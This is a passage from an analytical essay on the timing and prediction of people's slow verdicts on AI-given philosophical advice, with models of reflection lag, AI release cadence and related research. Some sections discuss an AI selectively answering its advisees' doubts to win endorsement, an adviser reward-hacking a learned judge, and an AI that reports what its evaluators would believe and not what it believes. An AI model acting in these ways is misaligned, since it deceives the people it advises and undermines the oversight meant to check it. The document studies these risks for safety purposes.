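| 12 | 6.6 | 67% | 58% | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 120 | 18 | 95% | 86% | 0.82 | 0.78 |

Nobody has measured τ or σ for philosophical advice, so the trustees can't use the table to decide when to hold their meeting. The table does show that when σ grows from 3 months to 120, the best lag grows only about sevenfold, because nearly all the objections have arrived by then and further waiting gains little. A moderate error in the lag also loses fairly little value. With σ at 12 months, a foundation that waits half as long as it should still gets 83% of the best value, and one that waits twice as long gets 77%. Waiting a year when relevance fades within months does much more harm, losing about nine-tenths of the value.

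If relevance fades for several independent reasons, their rates add, so the fastest matters most. Suppose new influences alone give a σ of 60 months and departing trustees alone give a σ of 30 months. Together they give a σ of 20 months and a best lag of 8.8 months. If the AI also goes out of date with a σ of 5 months, the combined σ drops to 4 months and the best lag to 3.1 months.

People can spot some bad advice immediately, so the formula is too harsh in treating a first-day verdict as worthless. If that verdict already contains a share *b* of the information that reflection would ever provide, the best lag becomes τ ln((1 − *b*)(1 + σ/τ)), or zero if that is negative. With *b* at 40% and σ at 12 months, the best lag falls from 6.6 months to 3.5. With σ at 3 months, the best lag is zero, and the trustees should answer at once.

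In the model, speeding up reflection is also often better than extending it. If the foundation could bring the objections to the trustees six times as fast, for instance by paying critics to write in the first month, τ would fall to one month. With σ at 3 months, the best lag would then be 1.4 months, and the value of the verdict would rise from 0.15 to 0.47. This only works if the trustees can absorb the objections that quickly.

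A more serious weakness is that information never declines in this model. If an AI takes part in the reflection and answers the trustees' doubts selectively, every extra month gives it more chances to do so. The verdict could then get worse as the trustees learn more, in which case the best lag would be shorter than the formula gives.

### Deadlines for training, audits and decisions

A developer who wants to train the next model on people's verdicts needs those verdicts before training ends. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, added OpenAI's GPT-5 to its log of measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, in August 2025 and GPT-5.4 in April 2026, with three versions in between. METR's dates can trail the releases,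 but they suggest a new version about every two months. Training and testing take up part of each interval, so verdicts meant for the next model would have to arrive within weeks.

Late verdicts can still be useful for training, perhaps for longer than the interval between releases. If the trustees endorse the insect advice after a year, developers learn something about which advice people come to endorse, and they can use it in whatever model they are training by then. But older verdicts are a poorer guide to errors that developers haven't seen before. Suppose last year's model gave bad advice mostly by overlooking obvious objections, and this year's does it by answering them too smoothly. A year of verdicts on the old model would contain few examples of the new failure.

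An auditor needs verdicts that describe a model people still use. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November report, gives a sense of how quickly a record goes out of date. It measures a model by its time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the model can complete half the time. It estimates that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold during the trustees' year, but only by a factor of 1.6 during a lag of 2.4 months. The trend doesn't depend much on how METR times its human testers. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data with more realistic uncertainty about those times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would put growth over a year at roughly eightfold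 to thirteenfold. The time horizons themselves were much less certain.

Most of METR's tasks are in software, and skill at philosophical advice may improve at a different pace. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR also gave models tasks that demand judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations, and that its staff considered none of the results useful. But within a year, models had moved from "clearly below the bar" on this task to "borderline above the bar". If advice on ethics improves at a similar pace, an auditor who waits a year will publish a grade for a noticeably weaker adviser than the one people are using by then.

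Audits fall behind new models even when they don't include a wait for reflection. METR says it takes at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model on tasks that a computer can mostly score. In May 2026, METR listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 in its log as recent models it had not yet measured. An auditor of philosophical advice could partly catch up by asking the new model the old questions. If it gives the same advice for the same reasons on 30 of 40 questions, the year-old verdicts on those 30 still apply, and only the other 10 need new ones. But the auditor would have to judge what counts as the same reasons, and a newer model might argue so much better for the same conclusion that people would respond to it differently.

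Trustees who want to know whether to keep funding insect work are in the easiest position. Their question is about insects, so it doesn't matter whether the AI is still in service. Their σ might be many years, which would put them near the bottom row of the table, with a best lag of about 18 months. They can wait until the decision becomes hard to reverse. If the foundation must sign a ten-year lease on a laboratory in month nine, the trustees should give their verdict by then, and in the model they would still get 88% of the value of waiting 18 months. If they can easily reopen the decision, they can act on a provisional verdict and revisit it later.

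Considered opinion about philosophy probably changes far more slowly than AI does. The PhilPapers surveys asked professional philosophers for their views in 2009 and again in 2020, a gap more than fifty times as long as the one between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Two surveys of the same people give a rough estimate of σ. To take invented percentages, if 80% of them gave the same answer to a question both times, and people switched at a steady rate, σ would be about 49 years. If only 60% did, it would be about 22 years. The calculation misses anyone who changed their mind and changed it back, and it can't show whether the people who switched moved towards the truth. But if an auditor combines this rate with the rate for a model that is replaced after a few months, the philosophers' rate hardly affects the result.

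### The labour of slow verdicts

Reflection also takes people's working time, as well as calendar time. An example from a 2024 discussion on Wei Dai's page on the forum LessWrong involves 1,000 labels (judgments for an AI to learn from) that each take a person five days, or 5,000 days of work in total. A hundred people could do this in 50 working days, or ten weeks, which is almost as long as the interval between the releases of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. If three people judged each question, the same hundred would need 30 weeks.

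A developer with enough money can shorten this by hiring a thousand people, who could produce the 1,000 labels in a week. But hiring more people can't shorten the lag, because two trustees who each reflect for six months can't replace one who reflects for a year. If each of the hundred people spread their 50 days of work over a year to allow more time for reflection on every question, the labour would stay the same, but no label would be ready until the year ended. Five days of full-time study might also produce a different verdict from five days spread over a year, and no experiment described so far compares the two.

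### Predicting slow judgments from quick ones

Another way to avoid the wait is to predict what people would say at the end of it. The simulated outcomes in the shopping experiment did something similar, and so would the AI that serves a chain of near-future judges. An early attempt at predicting this directly came from the University of Oxford and Ought, a research organisation that wanted to use machine learning to support careful thinking. According to Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a single slow judgment might take five hours of research, so a large dataset of them is impractical to collect. Quick judgments are much easier to collect, so a model could learn from many of them and a few slow ones.

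Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people, who gave the probability that a statement was true. Some statements were Fermi questions, which called for rough estimates, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, and people could not look anything up. Others were claims by American politicians and journalists, which people could research with a search engine.

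Each person answered the same question three times. On a Fermi question, they had 15 seconds for a first answer, another 60 seconds to revise it, and then another 180. For the political claims, the three periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The slowest judgments therefore came after a little over four minutes on Fermi questions and eight minutes on political claims.

The researchers then hid some of the slow answers and had several algorithms predict them. They measured the error as the average squared difference between the predicted and actual probability. Always guessing 50% gave an error of 0.138 on the Fermi questions, and the best algorithm reduced it to 0.098. The improvement on the political claims was smaller, from 0.137 to 0.123. When the researchers removed 97% of the slow answers from the training data, the lowest errors rose to 0.112 and 0.127 respectively, so quick answers preserved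 part of the benefit.

Evans and colleagues also tried a predictor that was given the correct answers and predicted that everyone would give them with full confidence. Its errors were 0.216 and 0.242, much higher than those from guessing 50% every time. People were often unsure or wrong even after several minutes, and a predictor of their verdicts has to reproduce that. A system with exactly the right answer about how much insects matter could therefore be bad at predicting the trustees' verdict.

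The researchers concluded that their dataset was inadequate for three reasons. First, slow answers were more accurate than quick ones, but by less than they had hoped, so an algorithm could learn little from the difference. Second, they couldn't distinguish real differences between people from noise. The best two-thirds of participants might all have been equally good, and an algorithm can't learn that one person is reliable on science and another on sport if the data don't show it. Third, there were fewer than 2,500 questions of each kind, too few for the algorithms of the time to learn from the wording which ones people would find hard. The researchers recommended tasks that reward more thinking, many more answers per person, and answers that carry more information than the probability that a statement is true. They noted that the questions need not have objective answers, and started collecting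 researchers' opinions of machine learning papers, but too few volunteers took part.

Today's language models have largely removed one of these obstacles, since they can reason about a question without having seen thousands like it. The other two obstacles to predicting the trustees' verdicts remain. A year of reflection may change the verdicts little, or in ways that look like noise, and each board produces only a few verdicts to learn from.

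### Predicting how experts rate arguments

More recent work is closer to philosophy. For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) had experts rate critiques of short texts on ethics, decision theory, AI safety and similar subjects. They reason that people can often agree on how good an argument is while disagreeing about the conclusion. For instance, a utilitarian can accept that infinite quantities of well-being are a real difficulty for utilitarianism. The experts scored each critique on several points, including how central its target was, how strongly it attacked that target, and whether its claims were correct, and then gave it an overall rating from 0 to 1.

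One text argues that an "ought" can be derived from purely factual premises. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so it concludes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". The three experts gave this critique between 0 and 0.05 overall, because the premise only reports what somebody believes. Another critique is that the second premise contains the moral claim, since it implies that Bertie ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks he ought to do. The experts gave this one at least 0.95. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, overrated the weak critique, scoring its strength at 0.9.

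The original dataset held 951 critiques, and it has since grown to 1,461 critiques with 2,140 expert ratings, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the first 951, while no other expert rated more than 211. A model that predicts these ratings well has therefore mostly learned how Cooper, a careful philosopher, judges arguments, which is useful if Cooper's judgment is good. Rating a short text usually takes 5 to 15 minutes, which is quick by the trustees' standards. When experts disagreed strongly, they discussed the critique and could revise their ratings, and the dataset keeps both versions. A collection of such revisions would be closer to what the foundation needs, since it would show how verdicts change when people hear a point they had missed.

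*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* used these ratings to train Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, to rate critiques. It measured how often the model put two critiques of the same text in the wrong order, giving more weight to mistakes where the expert had rated the two far apart. On one set of unseen critiques, training reduced this error from 0.111 to 0.076, and longer training on only 262 critiques reduced it to 0.053. Rewording the critiques did not remove the improvement, so the model had not simply memorised the phrasing of good ones.

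Most of the gain came from bad AI-written critiques. Before training, the model gave a score of at least 0.9 to 29% of the worst AI-written critiques, compared with 10% of the worst human-written ones. After training, it gave none of them such a score. The model may have initially scored critiques highly for fluent, confident writing rather than good reasoning. The gap may also exist because the dataset's creators deliberately included AI-written critiques that other models overrated. Either way, an off-the-shelf model used to predict the trustees' verdict could make the same error, because the advice it has to assess will also be fluent and AI-written.

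Letting several predictors confer might improve their predictions. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) reports that small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made better collective judgments after discussing a question than when the researchers combined their separate answers. The improvement appeared in four kinds of task, including one that compared the models' evaluations with a human expert verdict, but only when the models came from different families. In late 2026, models were still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's tests, Newsroom America reports.

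These systems all predict how an expert rates an argument within minutes, while the foundation wants to know whether an advisee will think the advice was right after months. The foundation could start collecting this data itself by recording each trustee's verdict after a day, a month and a year. A model could then learn to predict the later verdicts from the earlier ones, much as Evans and colleagues intended. One board would never provide enough examples, so many foundations would have to pool their records.

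### What a predicted verdict inherits

Even a perfect predictor is no more informative than the verdicts it predicts. In the earlier example, the AI persuaded half of the people who would otherwise have rejected its advice, so people endorsed 90% of right advice and 65% of wrong advice. A model trained on those verdicts will learn to predict endorsement at the same rates. Its prediction that the trustees will endorse the advice therefore has a likelihood ratio of at most 1.38, the same as the endorsement itself. The foundation gets its answer a year sooner, but the answer still reflects the AI's influence.

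Developers can, however, choose whose verdicts to train on. They could use people who reflected without the AI, who endorse 80% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice in the same example. Suppose a predictor matches these people's verdicts 90% of the time, and its errors are equally likely whether the advice is right or wrong. Those errors weaken the evidence as much as randomly flipping a tenth of real verdicts did, reducing the likelihood ratio of an endorsement to 2.18. If the predictor matched them only two-thirds of the time, the ratio would be 1.38, the same as for an endorsement from the influenced trustees. So even a mediocre predictor of independent verdicts can provide stronger evidence when it predicts an endorsement than a real endorsement from someone the AI has influenced. This doesn't hold for rejections. An influenced trustee's rejection keeps its ratio of 3.5, while a rejection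 predicted with two-thirds accuracy has a ratio of only 1.4, so the foundation should still take its trustees' rejections seriously.

The assumption about errors fails once developers train an adviser to get high scores from the predictor. Suppose one in twenty of the adviser's drafts contains an error that makes the predictor score it above every draft without such an error. If the adviser writes twenty drafts and submits the one with the highest score, it will submit one of these flawed drafts 64% of the time. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* calls this kind of exploitation, known as reward hacking, a major challenge for anyone who uses such a judge to train other models.

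Somebody therefore has to keep collecting real verdicts after long waits to check the predictions. The foundation might pick 100 pieces of advice at random and ask the advisees about them a year later. If the predictor was right about 85 of them, its true accuracy is probably between 78% and 92%. The foundation should also check some of the advice with the highest predicted scores, because advice that exploits the predictor's errors would be concentrated there.

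These checks are always out of date. The one-year verdicts that reach the foundation in December 2026 concern advice from December 2025, and nobody yet knows whether the predictor works on the latest model's arguments. A one-month check can give an earlier warning. If the predictor starts to misjudge what people think after a month, there is little reason to trust its one-year predictions. But a predictor that passes this check could still fail later, particularly if the newer model's arguments contain flaws that take people a long time to find.

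### Could an AI simply say whether its advice is right?

If a developer could train the AI to report honestly whether it believes its own advice, they might not need to wait for the later verdict or predict it. But in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), Friedl, Ward and colleagues prove that a large class of training methods can't guarantee honest reports. They formalize Christiano and colleagues' problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows.

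They call an answer honest if it is the one the AI considers most probable. An evaluation simulator gives the answer that its evaluator would consider true. In one of their examples, an AI learns to say whether computer code is correct, and a human engineer marks its answers. If the engineer never made a mistake during training, an honest AI and an evaluation simulator would give identical answers and get full marks. Their answers would differ only later, on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

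The impossibility theorem covers evaluators who make no mistakes in training but would make some in situations outside it. If a training method doesn't favour any one of the AIs that perform optimally in training, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest AI. The theorem doesn't show that this will happen or even that it is likely. It applies only to methods based on the AI's behaviour. A method that examined how an AI reaches its answers might be able to favour the honest AI, and Friedl and colleagues suggest research in that direction.

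A companion theorem deals with evaluators who make mistakes during training. If the AI can learn how those mistakes arise, every AI that performs optimally by the evaluator's marks is an evaluation simulator, so the dishonest result is certain. This is closer to the trustees' situation, because people's errors follow regular patterns, such as the effects of wording. A year of reflection might remove some of these errors, but an AI would still gain by anticipating any learnable ones that remained.

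Both theorems make the simplifying assumptions that the AI performs optimally however its circumstances change, that it and its developers describe the world in terms of the same variables, and that every question asks for the value of one of those variables. The question of whether beetles feel pain fits these assumptions fairly well, but the question of how much their pain should count fits only if there is an independent fact about how much it should count. If the right weight is instead whatever the trustees would endorse under ideal conditions, the hidden quantity is that ideal verdict, and an AI that had learned to predict their actual verdicts could still misreport it.

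The foundation can still ask the AI two questions, whether the trustees will endorse the advice in a year and whether the advice is right. If the AI answers yes to the first and no to the second, that would be a valuable warning. If it answers yes to both, the trustees learn very little, because an evaluation simulator would also answer yes to both whenever it expected them to be persuaded.
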